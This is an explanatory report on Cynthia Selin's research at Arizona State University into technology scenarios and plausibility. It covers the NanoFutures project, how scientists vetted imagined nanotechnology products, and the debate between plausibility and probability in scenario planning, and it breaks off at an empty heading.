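# Cynthia Selin's research on scenarios and plausibility at Arizona State University

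## Who Cynthia Selin is and why plausibility became her question

Cynthia Selin is a social scientist at Arizona State University (ASU) who studies how people imagine the future of new technologies and how those imagined futures affect present decisions. Much of her work concerns scenarios, which are stories of how the future could unfold, usually written in small contrasting sets. She asks what makes such a story plausible before anyone can check it against events. She has also built scenarios on subjects ranging from nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre) to human genome editing.

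Selin's work is useful to anyone who has to think about a technology before its effects exist. It contains procedures for describing a future product, testing the description with people who know the science, and opening it to people who might have to live with the result. It contains no forecasts, because her methods start from the premise, stated in *Negotiating Plausibility* (2011), that nobody can accurately predict the outcomes of technological change.

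### Career

Selin studied nanotechnology and scenarios from the start. Her curriculum vitae lists an undergraduate thesis on the promise and peril of nanotechnology (Santa Cruz, 1996) and a master's thesis on scenario planning (Roskilde and Maastricht, 2000). Her doctoral thesis, completed at Copenhagen Business School in 2006, is titled *Volatile Visions: Transactions in Anticipatory Knowledge*. Anticipatory knowledge is, roughly, what people think they know about the future.

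In 2006 she moved to Arizona as a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Nanotechnology in Society (CNS-ASU), which the US National Science Foundation funded with two successive grants from 2005 to 2016. A year later she also took a post at the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), an older ASU body that studies the social outcomes of science policy. From 2013 she taught in the Oxford Scenarios Programme, a week-long course at Oxford's Saïd Business School that trains about forty professionals and scholars at a time. She founded ASU's Center for the Study of Futures in 2016 and directed it until 2023. In her last years as director she led scenario work on human genome editing, with a two-day expert workshop and four public forums that drew more than 300 people.

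Arizona State University's staff directory page, *Cynthia Selin*, lists her as an associate professor in the School of Sustainability and the School for the Future of Innovation in Society, with a research course in spring 2026. It also lists her as director of the Center for the Study of Futures, which is out of date if her curriculum vitae is right. The author's note to an article of December 2025 describes her as a strategy consultant and Oxford associate fellow and does not mention ASU. The most likely explanation is that she still holds the ASU post and now does much of her work with organisations outside the university.

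### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem behind all this work is usually called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. People can easily change a technology early in its life, when they cannot know what it will do, but by the time they know, it is hard to change.

Plastic packaging shows both halves of the problem. When manufacturers began selling it in quantity in the mid-twentieth century, changing course would have been easy, but there was too little waste for anyone to measure how long it would last in the sea. By the time researchers had the measurements, petrochemical plants, supermarkets and household habits all depended on the material.

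In what economists call path dependence, each investment in a technology makes the next investment of the same kind more attractive, until the alternatives disappear, including some that might have been better. Selin therefore rejects waiting to see what happens. She also rejects prediction, because it assumes that innovation is linear and that the past is a good guide to its course. The remaining option is to think about consequences while choices are still open, without pretending to know which consequences will occur.

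The dilemma is a matter of degree, of course. Governments did eventually take lead out of petrol, decades late and at some cost. And some things about the future are knowable even at the start, a point that has become more prominent in Selin's recent writing. Selin (2025), in *Assess What Is Certain in a Sea of Unknowns*, warns managers against treating the future as a blank canvas. She sorts what is already fixed, or nearly so, into five types:

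- material and physical: geography, infrastructure, natural resources;
- knowledge-driven: standard measures and expert habits that define what counts as true;
- temporal: the inertia of past decisions and long planning cycles;
- political and economic: arrangements that last because powerful interests uphold them;
- normative and cultural: values so familiar that people take them for granted.

Selin also discusses plastics in her article. She suggests that all scenarios about the future of waste should include the persistence of plastics, the material limits of recycling and the incentives around petrochemicals, however much the scenarios otherwise differ. Lock-in is a problem for regulators, but it is also useful to scenario writers because it narrows what could plausibly come next. Selin cautions that certainties can expire. A change of government, for example, can end a regulatory timetable,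 though it cannot reverse the ageing of a population.

### Anticipatory governance and the 2003 nanotechnology act

Selin and her ASU colleagues developed anticipatory governance in response to this dilemma. In a 2008 handbook chapter, Daniel Barben, Erik Fisher, Selin and David Guston defined it as a capacity to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape" the questions that new technologies raise. It combines foresight, public engagement, and work inside laboratories with the researchers developing the technology. The combination matters because nobody acts on the stories that foresight produces by itself, and without the other activities, public engagement means discussing a technology that does not exist yet and that few people can picture.

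American nanotechnology policy gave the approach its institutions. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, included money for "societal and ethical implications" from its launch in 2000. Schummer, in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, thinks that engineers and policymakers had learned from the consumer revolt against genetically modified organisms and from debates over the Human Genome Project. In 2003 Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, Public Law 108-153. CNS-ASU took its task from the act's mandate, which, as Selin describes it, was for social scientists to work alongside nanotechnology research in a way that could improve its outcomes.

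The motives for the societal part of the act were mixed. Mody (2008) reports in *The larger world of nano* that it was in large part a defence against bad publicity from Bill Joy's alarming 2000 essay in *Wired* and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, both of which depicted nanotechnology out of control. The fear seems to have been misplaced, since in one survey people who knew *Prey* viewed nanotechnology more favourably than others did. Many in the programme hoped that social scientists would forestall public resistance, but anticipatory governance only makes sense if their job is to help the public shape the technology.

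There is some evidence that the second job needed doing. Selin's complaint about technology policy is that a small group with similar interests makes most of the decisions and so sees only some of the options. Mody cites a 2007 survey of 1,015 American adults and 363 leading nanoscientists that bears this out:

| Expected harm from nanotechnology | Public | Nanoscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 30% |
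| Loss of US jobs | 38% | 6% |
| Arms race | 33% | 15% |
| New health problems | 20% | 30% |

The scientists worried more than the public about toxic particles, the risk they could study in a laboratory, and much less about jobs. Federal spending followed the scientists' order of concern, with $76.4 million planned in 2009 for research on environment, health and safety and $40.7 million for education, outreach and all other work on society. Scenarios written by nanoscientists alone would probably have left out unemployment, which worried more than a third of the public, though we can't tell from this evidence who was right about the future.

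The mandate also required social scientists, who normally study things that have happened, to go into laboratories, advise policymakers and talk to the public about the consequences of products, most of which did not exist yet. Selin asked how one studies the implications of "something that has yet to occur" and what would count as credible data about it.

### Foresight, scenarios and four kinds of future

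She turned to foresight, which is organised work on possible futures, meant to inform present choices. Its practitioners do not claim to predict. Their best-known tool is the scenario, which, unlike a forecast, describes what might happen rather than what will. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* traces the formal use of scenarios to the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s, where researchers described states of the world in which to compare weapons systems and military strategies. It defines a scenario as a consistent and plausible picture of a possible future reality that informs a policy debate.

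Futures researchers commonly distinguish four kinds of future: possible, plausible, probable and desirable. One technology can illustrate all of them. Suppose that a city could sequence the DNA in its sewage fast enough to screen its residents for disease. (Selin ran a workshop on the future of wastewater sensing at ASU in 2015, though the futures that follow are made up for illustration.)

A *possible* future is one that no law of nature or logic rules out. A sensor in every drain that recognises each resident from a trace of DNA is possible, even if nobody knows how to build it. For a future to be *plausible*, there must also be reasons to think that the present could lead there. It is plausible that sequencing gets cheaper, a health agency that already samples sewage begins to test street by street, and the police ask for the data, because every step has a familiar cause. A *probable*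 future comes with a likelihood. For example, a forecaster might estimate a 70% chance that most large American cities will sequence their sewage weekly by 2035. A *desirable* future is one that somebody wants, such as one where the agency catches outbreaks days earlier and the law forbids anyone to trace a sample to a household.

Desirability is independent of the other three, since people can want an unlikely future or dread one that is nearly certain. It also depends on who is asked. A police chief, for example, may prefer the version without the legal ban.

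Plausibility is harder to distinguish from probability. If four scenarios exclude one another, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so raising one can mean lowering another. Plausibility does not obviously work like that, because all four can be plausible at once, and a scenario planner normally wants them to be. Researchers disagree about whether this makes plausibility a separate kind of judgement or whether it is only probability without numbers.

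### Expectations, trust and the turn to plausibility

Two of Selin's early papers explain why the question came to matter to her. The first, *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), examines how claims about the future shaped that field. The official definition of nanotechnology, operations at the scale of 10⁻⁹ metres, had little appeal, and the excitement came from remarkable promises. Selin finds that these speculative claims gave the field its legitimacy and helped to settle what counted as nanotechnology. On her account, the field was at first more dream than reality. Its advocates later shifted the term's meaning towards the present so that nanotechnology could begin to deliver on their promises, and arguments over timing became arguments over power and standing.

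On this view, a story about a future technology influences people before anyone can say whether it is true. A reader of a confident scenario should therefore ask who benefits if people believe it now, as well as whether it could happen. But the reader can't learn from a history of rhetoric which promises deserved belief, since some extravagant ones come true.

The second paper, *Trust and the illusive force of scenarios* (2006), deals directly with belief. Selin argues that truth is the wrong standard for scenarios because, by definition, they describe futures that may never arrive. Their makers intend them to provoke and to help with strategy. Yet people act on them, change their minds because of them and reach agreement around them. She asks where that authority comes from, and looks for it in the planning process, the participants and the finished product. She concludes that scenarios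 carry values to varying degrees, and that these values depend on how people produced the scenarios.

This is a good account of how a scenario persuades, but trust can be misplaced. A scenario may win trust through a famous sponsor or good prose, and a careful one may fail to win it because it has neither. If a scenario can't be checked for truth and trust is unreliable, the person judging it needs some other test. The usual definitions offer plausibility. Both the European Environment Agency's definition and the one Selin quotes in 2006, "different but equally plausible futures", rely on the word *plausible* without explaining it.

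At CNS-ASU the gap became a practical problem. Public talk about nanotechnology ranged from machines that would eat cancer cells to self-copying robots that would consume the planet, and Selin noticed that people often reacted by dismissing future applications as impossible. Either way, discussion of early choices never got going. Limiting it to plausible futures seemed a way to sustain it, but she and her colleagues found little clarity or scholarship on what that limit meant. CSPO's *Library* records a talk titled "Plausibility" that she gave in November 2009 at an ASU workshop on the subject, and CSPO and CNS-ASU pursued the concept together in their Plausibility Project. She considered a full theory premature, but CNS-ASU staff still had to decide which imagined products were plausible enough to show the public in NanoFutures, a scenario exercise.

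## Writing scenes of future technology and checking them with scientists and the public

NanoFutures was a research project and a public website, which CNS-ASU opened in May 2008. The staff wrote short descriptions of products that nanotechnology might make possible, asked scientists whether the products could work, and then invited a wider group to argue about them online. Selin calls these steps development, vetting and deliberation. In *Negotiating Plausibility*, she describes them in enough detail for others to repeat them and is open about what went badly.

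### Writing the scenes

The centre's research theme for 2007–08 was human identity, enhancement and biology, so the team looked for products that would alter or monitor people. They collected claims from scientific papers, popular science and science fiction, and a group from several disciplines turned these into ten descriptions, some of products a few years away and others much more distant. Six reached the website:

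- *Engineered Tissues*: a printing system makes tissue with its own blood vessels, as a step towards new organs.
- *Living with a Brain Chip*: an implant feeds information into the brain while the user rests.
- *Automated Sewer Surveillance*: very fast sequencing of the DNA in waste water screens large populations.
- *Disease Detector*: a device tracks a person's protein levels for signs of illness before any symptoms.
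- *Barless Prison*: prisoners carry an injected drug that limits their movement if they cross a boundary and a radio signal activates it.
- *Bionic Eyes*: an implant looks like a normal eye but adds magnification, infrared and night vision.

Selin calls such a description a scene. A scenario usually has a plot and a political and economic setting, whereas a scene reads more like technical sales literature. It explains what the product does and how, but not who buys it, who regulates it or who suffers from it. She describes the scenes as deliberately naive. If the staff had written that insurers use the Disease Detector to turn customers away, most readers would probably have discussed insurance. Leaving out the social effects let the staff find out which ones readers thought of on their own.

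The scenes were never completely blank, though. Readers who see "surveillance" in a title already know what to worry about, and nobody can describe a Barless Prison without mentioning prisoners. Selin admits that she and her colleagues also directed the conversation by starting with one scene rather than another. They tried to balance the fields, the timescales and the mix of hopeful and disturbing products. In her view, a set of wholly good or wholly bad scenes would have been propaganda, but strictly pairing good scenes with bad ones would have imposed the team's own judgement of which was which, when the project was meant to find out how other people judged them.

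Describing futures as products also has a drawback. Products make nanotechnology easier to discuss, because most people can picture somebody using an artificial eye. But they also bring to mind buyers and markets, so a reader of *Bionic Eyes* is more likely to ask who could afford one than whether people should improve on healthy eyes at all. Selin accepts that the framing may undermine deeper reflection on enhancement, identity and religion. The framing also leaves out futures that contain no new product, such as one in which a government stops funding the research.

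### Vetting the scenes with scientists

CNS-ASU staff then took the scenes to ASU scientists and engineers with relevant expertise, mostly in small workshops. They asked them to look for "glaring technical reasons" why a scene would fail, and put four questions to them:

1. Is the technology possible on current understanding, and is the description complete and accurate?
2. Does the scene capture what is interesting about this line of research?
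3. Is there a more elegant or effective way to achieve a similar function?
4. What changes would make the scene more plausible?

The scientists quickly pointed out that nobody was doing the work in question. The facilitator would then ask whether the device would work if researchers got past a particular obstacle, then move on to the next one. This questioning is probably the most reusable part of the method, because many careful scientists can say what a brain chip depends on, even though few will say whether one will exist.

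Participants also listed the search terms they would use to start a research project on the product, from the specific ("neuron chip") to the general ("bionano"). Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology searched a set of 4,700 publications for these terms and reported the leading papers, authors, institutions and countries. In an earlier draft of her paper, Selin wrote that the search helped establish that the products were "underway in the lab". In the published version, she more cautiously treats continuing research as a sign that the products could be plausible. The caution is right, because a literature search measures only research activity, and a search on cold fusion would also return leading authors and institutions.

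Finally, the workshop drew up a roadmap by working backwards from the finished product. The group listed current research, the direction it would have to take and the obstacles, and estimated when researchers might overcome each one. For the sewer scene, a group might start from a screened city and ask how cheap each sample would have to be, then how a laboratory would separate the DNA of thousands of people. Some groups found a better way to build the product during this step, and the team revised the scene. The dates are the weakest part of a roadmap because they are forecasts, which the method otherwise avoids. Selin warns that visions of technology tend to overestimate the speed of technical change and underestimate how long people take to adopt or reject the result.

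Selin calls the combination of workshop, search and roadmap "triangulation" and offers it as a substitute for validation where validation is impossible. The checks are not independent, because the same scientists judged the scene, supplied the search terms and drew the roadmap. A blind spot they shared could go undetected in all three. In the draft, Selin conceded that the process might seem scientifically deficient, but she thought it better than the usual practice, in which one technically trained person predicts what more funding for their own field will do for society. Much writing about new technology fits that description, though improving on it is a modest standard.

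### Three results

A senior scientist and his laboratory approved the sewer scene at once, replying, "Yes, that is exactly how it would work." They were approving only the mechanism. The public could discuss on the website whether a city would pay for such a system and whether its residents would tolerate it. Health agencies have since routinely tracked the coronavirus in sewage, although they look for the virus rather than residents' own DNA.

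The original brain chip scene had a single chip, but scientists did not know enough about how the brain processes memory to say where it should go. The team changed it to a network of chips, which does not depend on one location being right. Scenario writers can often similarly choose the version of a technology that depends on fewer unknowns. This is risky because a vaguer design is also harder to refute. Using more chips still leaves unexplained how any chip would put usable information into a memory.

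The third case was an adjustable tattoo. In the scene, a tattooist injects magnetic ink under the skin and the wearer rearranges the design with small electromagnets. An engineer at ASU's Center for Solid State Sciences explained that this would fail. The ink had to slide sideways beneath the skin, but a magnet strong enough to move the particles would pull them straight towards itself and out of the tissue. He showed this with the equations for particles in fields of different strengths. He then suggested a removable tattoo instead. A tattooist could inject magnetic ink in a fixed design and later take all of it out with a magnet, which known calculations supported.

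The rejection of the tattoo is the best evidence that the vetting was more than a formality. The vetting reduced ten scenes to six, but Selin explains only this rejection. The removable version of the tattoo is not among the six scenes that the public saw. Anyone who copies the procedure should record each dropped scene and the reason for dropping it, so that readers can tell technical rejections from editorial taste.

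Recruiting scientists was the hardest part. The team began with a mass mailing to ASU researchers and even delivered scenes by hand. It then switched to focus groups but held only one session, and the later workshops mostly involved scientists who already knew CNS-ASU or had worked on science policy. Selin was surprised that these participants argued so little about what was fact and what was fiction. The scenes may have been good, but participants who came because they liked the project were also unlikely to dismiss it. In *Making Futures Public*, a Vienna master's thesis that compares NanoFutures with two European projects, Rieder (2013) concludes that such research requires a wide range of cultural and methodological resources. Personal connections were evidently among the most important of these in Arizona.

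CNS-ASU planned to improve on its first round with a second one on energy. According to its *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2008 to September 30, 2009*, the staff had written eight new scenes and intended to survey scientists whom Georgia Tech had found through their publications, which would at least have brought in people the center didn't already know.

### Opening the scenes to the public

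The people invited to the website included members of the Society for Social Studies of Science, ASU alumni, citizens from an earlier CNS-ASU forum, nanotechnology enthusiasts, policy analysts from the CSPO community, campaign groups, and scientists with federal nanotechnology grants. Selin does not claim that they represented the American public, and people without internet access could not take part.

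Foresight Institute's *Nanodot readers invited to create/edit nano-scenarios* reproduces the invitation, which asked for thirty minutes of readers' time under the slogan "READ, REVISE, RANT". Visitors could read the scenes, discuss them in a forum, write their own, or use a wiki to develop a scene into a scenario by adding details such as laws, costs and religious views. CNS-ASU told them that scientists had evaluated the technical side and that it was up to them to judge social, economic, ethical, environmental and political plausibility, and whether they wanted the product at all.

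Selin and Hudson (2010), in *Envisioning nanotechnology*, asked how far this led to "genuine dialogue". Invitations went out through organisations whose members might have numbered thousands, but CNS-ASU told its funder that the number of responses was "obviously disappointing" for a dialogue meant to sustain itself.

The posts that did arrive were often good. One visitor expected the Disease Detector to be expensive at first and to widen the gap in health between rich and poor. Another thought it would lead doctors to treat illnesses that the body would have fought off unaided, and that the treatment would make people ill. Readers of the sewer scene saw that the police could use the system to trace criminals or illegal immigrants, and readers of *Engineered Tissues* went from discussing organs to discussing edible meat. Some also answered each other. Two of them, apparently without prompting,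 took up the dispute over timing behind the Collingridge dilemma. One wrote that engineers should build the technology first and let people argue about ethics afterwards, and the other replied that people had to address these questions early.

Most visitors reasoned by analogy with existing things. They knew that researchers had hacked pacemakers, so they asked who would protect a brain chip. They compared the Disease Detector with the debate at the time over insurers and genetic tests. A scenario writer can therefore find many of the likely objections to a new product by looking at the most similar existing one. But people who reason this way will tend to miss anything that has no precedent.

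The website thus worked fairly well for collecting concerns but poorly for holding a conversation. CNS-ASU reached much the same conclusion and planned to take the energy scenes to groups that already had a stake in the subject.

### Von Schomberg's objections

The journal published Selin's paper with a commentary by René von Schomberg, a European Commission official writing in a personal capacity. In *On Identifying Plausibility and Deliberative Public Policy*, von Schomberg (2011) welcomes the project but thinks analysts should first set out the links between technologies and social problems, instead of beginning with naive scenes. He argues that every product answers some problem and that scientists usually leave their definition of the problem unstated. On his reading, the Disease Detector rests on the idea that medicine must identify every disease, even if no treatment exists or the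 person doesn't feel ill. A reader who accepts the device as the topic has partly accepted that idea, and prevention through changes in how people live may never come up.

Selin's paper partly answers this objection by arguing that researchers can't know in advance what other people will make of a technology, so they should leave the framing open and ask. The post about needless treatment supports her, because its writer found the weakness in the Disease Detector that worried von Schomberg without an expert's help. But this approach relies on somebody noticing such a weakness. The vetting questions don't help much either. The one on alternatives concerns other ways to achieve "a similar function", so a laboratory that answers it will propose a different detector. A scenario builder could easily meet most of the objection by adding a fifth question about what problem the product is supposed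 to solve and how people might solve it without the product.

Von Schomberg's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that scientists themselves sometimes disagree about what is plausible, as K. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley did in 2003 over whether molecular nanotechnology could work. In such cases, he argues, consulting more stakeholders only reproduces the disagreement, because each interest group picks the experts who suit it. He wants governments to assess the quality of the available knowledge, and the gaps in it, before using it in policy. NanoFutures had no procedure for this, and its workshops, each held in one university and sometimes in one laboratory, were poorly suited to revealing disagreements between disciplines.

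### How describing a future can change it

A scene can affect the future it describes, however well it has been checked. Selin argues that research on the future can alter what people intend, and therefore what they do. She cites the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy. The standard example is a bank run, in which depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A scene can also prevent what it describes. If a story about sewer surveillance led a city to ban the practice, the story would have served its purpose even though the events in it never happened.

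CNS-ASU reports one small case of this work changing research. In November 2007 Selin and the ASU scientist Stephen Johnston used a NanoFutures scene as the starting point for a two-day workshop on the "doc-in-a-box", a device Johnston's laboratory was developing to diagnose disease before symptoms appear. The participants built four scenarios. According to CNS-ASU, one graduate student took the problem of detecting incurable diseases so seriously that she switched her research from an exotic disease to a more common infectious one. The case involves a single student and comes from the organisers' own report to their funder. Still, she changed research in progress, which is the purpose of anticipatory governance, and she could do so because the research was hers, a choice that visitors to the website did not have.

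The effect isn't always welcome. Defence analysts were among the first outsiders interested in using the scenes, along with science teachers, museum staff and an environmental group. The team couldn't control what any of them would take from a story about disabling prisoners by radio. Selin also sees a risk that talk about the future will distract from the present, where people can often discuss toxicity or unequal access more meaningfully.

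### Later projects and who takes part

CNS-ASU already had evidence that a website was the wrong place for such discussions. In March 2008 it had run a National Citizens' Technology Forum on human enhancement at six sites, partly in person and partly online. The centre reported in its *Annual Report for Award #0531194* for 2007–08 that participants preferred meeting in person and finished even less confident than before that they could contribute to decisions about science and technology. The Futurescape City Tours, which Selin and her colleagues piloted in Phoenix in 2012, changed the setting and the order of events. About 90 citizens took part across six North American cities. They first met to say what they valued and wanted to change in their city, then walked through it with experts and civic leaders, taking photographs. They later used the photographs to discuss the future and showed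 them in a public exhibition.

The citizens set the agenda before any scientist had approved a topic. In *Envisioning Urban Nanotechnologies through the Futurescape City Tours*, Selin (2016) supports concern about the older order, in which scientists came first, by citing a study by Kerr and colleagues where lay people at public events readily deferred to experts. In Phoenix the participants chose public transport, solar energy, sprawl and the heat that a desert city traps. The walk also tied the discussion to roads and pipes that would still be there in twenty years, which guarded against what Selin calls "blank slate futuring". However, the discussion lost focus on nanotechnology, which few people would raise unprompted. Selin argues that the skills citizens gain are worthwhile in themselves, alongside the "elusive" goal of influencing policy. That is reasonable, though it makes success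 harder to check.

The human genome editing project went back to consulting experts first and holding public forums afterwards. But the technology already existed and the experts worked on scenarios, so social questions could come up before the forums. The curriculum vitae on Arizona State University's website lists a 2021 review by Nelson, Selin and Scott of how scholars discuss the governance of genome editing, and a 2023 paper by Nelson and Selin on seven open questions about its future. As a critical review, the 2021 paper is closer to the groundwork von Schomberg had asked for than anything in NanoFutures.

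## Deciding what plausible means and how it differs from probable

### The Plausibility Project

On 19 and 20 November 2009, Selin and Arnim Wiek, a sustainability researcher at ASU, brought scholars and practitioners to Arizona to discuss what plausibility is. CSPO and CNS-ASU ran the workshop with Oxford's Institute for Science, Innovation and Society. According to CSPO's *Plausibility Project Workshop*, the organisers wanted a survey of existing work, a list of the gaps in it, and a research agenda that showed who might fill each gap. They started from a rough idea of plausibility as a "reasoned verdict", though people often reach it with little reflection on norms, power or philosophy.

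The CSPO reading list had to draw on many fields. It includes a study of readers' eye movements, a paper on delusional speech, D. T. Suzuki's book on Zen and an essay by the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin. It also includes Stephen Millett's paper on whether scenarios should have probabilities.

A special issue of the *International Journal of Foresight and Innovation Policy* followed in 2013. In its introduction, *Pursuing plausibility*, Selin and Guimarães Pereira (2013) criticise institutions that "seek to calculate incalculable futures" and ask whether plausibility could lead to better decisions. They don't assume that it will cure failures of prediction or imagination. But calling a future incalculable already takes a side, because advocates of probability think people can put rough numbers on almost anything.

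*'It's All about What's Possible'*, a paper on futures researchers in the German armed forces, describes plausibility as a central guiding concept in government foresight over the past decade.

### Evidence, limits and imagination

One way to define plausibility is by evidence. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". They turn this standard into a set of indications and illustrate it with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. They argue that nobody can judge knowledge of the future by the criteria for knowledge of the past, so the criteria should depend on what the knowledge is for.

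Suppose a scenario has Phoenix halving its water use per person by 2050. To apply the standard, the scenario builder could look for another desert city that has done this, a successful trial in one neighbourhood, or a calculation of how much water goes on lawns and leaks. A builder who found nothing of the kind should probably rewrite the scenario. Builders can also look for such evidence about laws and habits, which the NanoFutures scientists did not vet.

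It is hard to say how much evidence is enough, and searching for precedents favours futures that resemble something in the past. There can also be good evidence for each part of a scenario without good evidence that all the parts will occur together.

Urueña (2019), in *Understanding “plausibility”*, finds no consensus on what the term means and distinguishes two uses of it. People can use plausibility as a limit, to decide which scenarios are good enough, or as an aid to anticipation, to think about what could happen and why. NanoFutures used it both ways, since its scientists ruled out the tattoo but helped improve other scenes.

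These two uses of plausibility can conflict. If a participant says that a health agency would never give its sewage data to the police, a facilitator who treats plausibility as a limit will drop the scenario in which it does, while one who treats it as an aid will ask which law prevents the transfer and what could change that law. It seems sensible to ask for reasons before excluding scenarios, because a group that excludes them first may never hear the assumptions behind its own judgements.

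### The case for probability

People who prefer probability worry that a good story can seem much more likely than it is. Take the sewage example from the start of the report and write it as five steps:

1. Sequencing becomes cheap enough to test every street each week.
2. The city's health agency starts to do so.
3. The police ask for the data.
4. A court lets them have it.
5. They trace a sample to one household.

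Suppose that a story has five steps, and that each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, even though each step is likely. With ten such steps, the probability would be about 11%.

Added detail makes this worse. If the court gives way because a child has disappeared, the fourth step becomes easier to believe. But the story with the missing child can't be more likely than the story without that detail, because the court might also give way for some other reason. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote that people use the plausibility of the scenarios that come to mind as a clue to how likely an event is. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, cite this as one sign that plausibility and probability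 are closely linked. So a scenario writer who refuses to give numbers doesn't stop readers from forming their own estimates, and a vivid story may push those estimates up.

But the 33% applies only to this route. The police could also get the data without going to court, or take their own samples. An outcome can be much more likely than any single story of how it happens, so a low probability for the story is not a reason to ignore the outcome.

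### Why scenario planners resist numbers

The planners' main reply is that probabilities require a complete list of outcomes. Derbyshire (2016), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, takes the argument from the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Suppose a planner gives three possible outcomes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If she then adds a fourth, she has to lower at least one of the others, because the total must stay at 100%. Shackle objected that thinking of a new possibility does not make the old ones any harder to bring about. He also thought that frequencies were useless for what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances in which people make them. Shell's decision to cut capacity around the oil crises of the 1970s was one, since the company couldn't repeat it under the same conditions to see how often it succeeded.

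The requirement to list every possible outcome is less demanding than it sounds. To estimate the chance that the police will trace a household through its sewage, a forecaster needs only two outcomes, that they will and that they won't. A forecaster with a longer list can reserve some probability for outcomes that nobody has thought of. Shackle objected that this merely admits that the list is incomplete. That is worth admitting, but the bigger problem is that nobody has good grounds for choosing between a reserve of 5% and one of 40%.

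Shell's own reason for avoiding probabilities seems stronger to a practitioner. Derbyshire reports that participants focused too much on the numbers and lost interest in examining futures that looked unlikely but could do great damage.

Shackle proposed to measure disbelief instead. The planner asks how much an outcome would surprise her, given how she sees the world now. Her answer can range from no surprise to complete astonishment. Several rival outcomes can all score zero, and adding a new one doesn't change the other scores. For each strategy, she then picks the gain and the loss that most hold her attention, given their size and how surprising they would be, and compares strategies on those pairs. This suits scenario planning well, but it doesn't obviously guard against the five-step story, because if none of the steps would surprise her, she has no reason to rate the whole story as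 more surprising.

Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reject the choice between plausibility and probability. They trace the history of both words, question the distinctions planners draw between them, and argue for a richer set of combinations, which they present as tentative. In Derbyshire's summary of their paper, the dispute reflects three cultural divisions: between qualitative and quantitative work, between people who want to approximate prediction and people who think it impossible, and between scenario planning as an art and as a science. If so, some planners choose a method because of the group they belong to rather than the problem they are working on. Derbyshire thinks that Shackle's arguments settle the matter in favour of plausibility.

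One way to combine the two is Millett's proposal to develop scenarios on the basis of plausibility and then attach subjective probabilities to them. Writing the scenarios first keeps the group from discarding a damaging future because it looks unlikely, and the later estimates can show that the most vivid story is not the most likely one. The probabilities may still dominate the discussion once managers see them, as they did at Shell, so a scenario builder could reasonably keep them in a separate document until the group has finished discussing what each future would require.

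### Testing the word "plausible"

Much of this argument assumes that people think differently when someone asks them for plausible futures rather than probable ones. The assumption is built into Intuitive Logics, the most common scenario method, which usually has eight stages:

1. Choose the issue.
2. List the forces that could affect it.
3. Group the forces into diagrams of cause and effect, each leading to one outcome.
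4. For each outcome, describe the two most extreme results that are still plausible.
5. Rank the groups by uncertainty and by effect on the issue, and keep the top two. These are the critical uncertainties.
6. Cross the two pairs of extreme results to make a grid of four futures.
7. Add details to each future.
8. Write each one as a story that explains how it came about.

The word *plausible* matters most at the fourth stage, where planners hope it will take people further from the present than *probable* would. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in September 2021 with 264 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. All were native English speakers with a degree or equivalent, but not experts on the topics. After a short training exercise, they studied diagrams of what drives coronavirus deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. The researchers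 gave them the figures for August 2021 (2,989 deaths and a median price of £264,244) and asked for a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for prices in August 2022. They asked each participant for only one kind of value, "surprising", "plausible" or "probable", and showed each a simple diagram for one topic and a more complex one for the other.

The main measure was the range between the high and low values. The table gives the differences between wordings as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

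| Wordings compared | Coronavirus deaths | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising and plausible | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Surprising and probable | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Plausible and probable | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.27 |

In every row, the first wording produced the wider range. The complexity of the diagrams had no significant effect. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people treat "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way, and that planners should ask for surprising values at the fourth stage instead.

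The result for "surprising" is convincing for house prices. With the simple diagram, the average range was £174,251 for "surprising", £100,123 for "plausible" and £66,413 for "probable". With the complex diagram, the averages were £212,619, £82,857 and £85,378, respectively. The evidence on deaths is weaker. "Surprising" gave an average range of 39,935 deaths with the simple diagram, but the standard deviation was about three times that, which suggests that a few very large answers account for much of the effect. With the complex diagram, "surprising" gave a slightly narrower range than "plausible".

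The similarity of "plausible" and "probable" is also less certain than the conclusion suggests. "Plausible" did widen the range for house prices, although the difference was small and significant only on a one-sided test. The researchers chose their sample size to detect medium effects, so they could easily have missed a small one for deaths.

In a questionnaire at the end, participants rated how well eleven statements described the word they had been given. In the "plausible" group, the ratings for a coherent chain of causes, a compelling story and the absence of obstacles tended to go together. Ratings for strong evidence and frequent past occurrence formed a separate cluster with likelihood. These participants apparently distinguished plausibility from likelihood, even though the distinction had little effect on their numbers. It is a little worrying that a compelling story was part of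 what they meant by plausible.

Someone using Intuitive Logics can easily apply this lesson by asking for plausible extremes, then asking what would be surprising, and comparing the answers. But the experiment measured how wide the ranges were, and a wider range isn't necessarily a better one. For example, a range of zero to a million deaths is sure to include the true number, but it is too wide to be useful.

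The experiment has less bearing on Selin's own approach, because she relied on discussion and the experiment included none. She also did not ask NanoFutures participants for extreme values or expect one word to change how they thought. The result does count against a weaker version of her position, in which a group replaces "probable" with "plausible" and expects its imagination to improve. It does not show whether discussion works better. Derbyshire and colleagues say that a full trial would need several hundred knowledgeable people, in matched teams, working for days on the same exercise, and that the practical difficulties may be insurmountable.

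### Nordmann's objections

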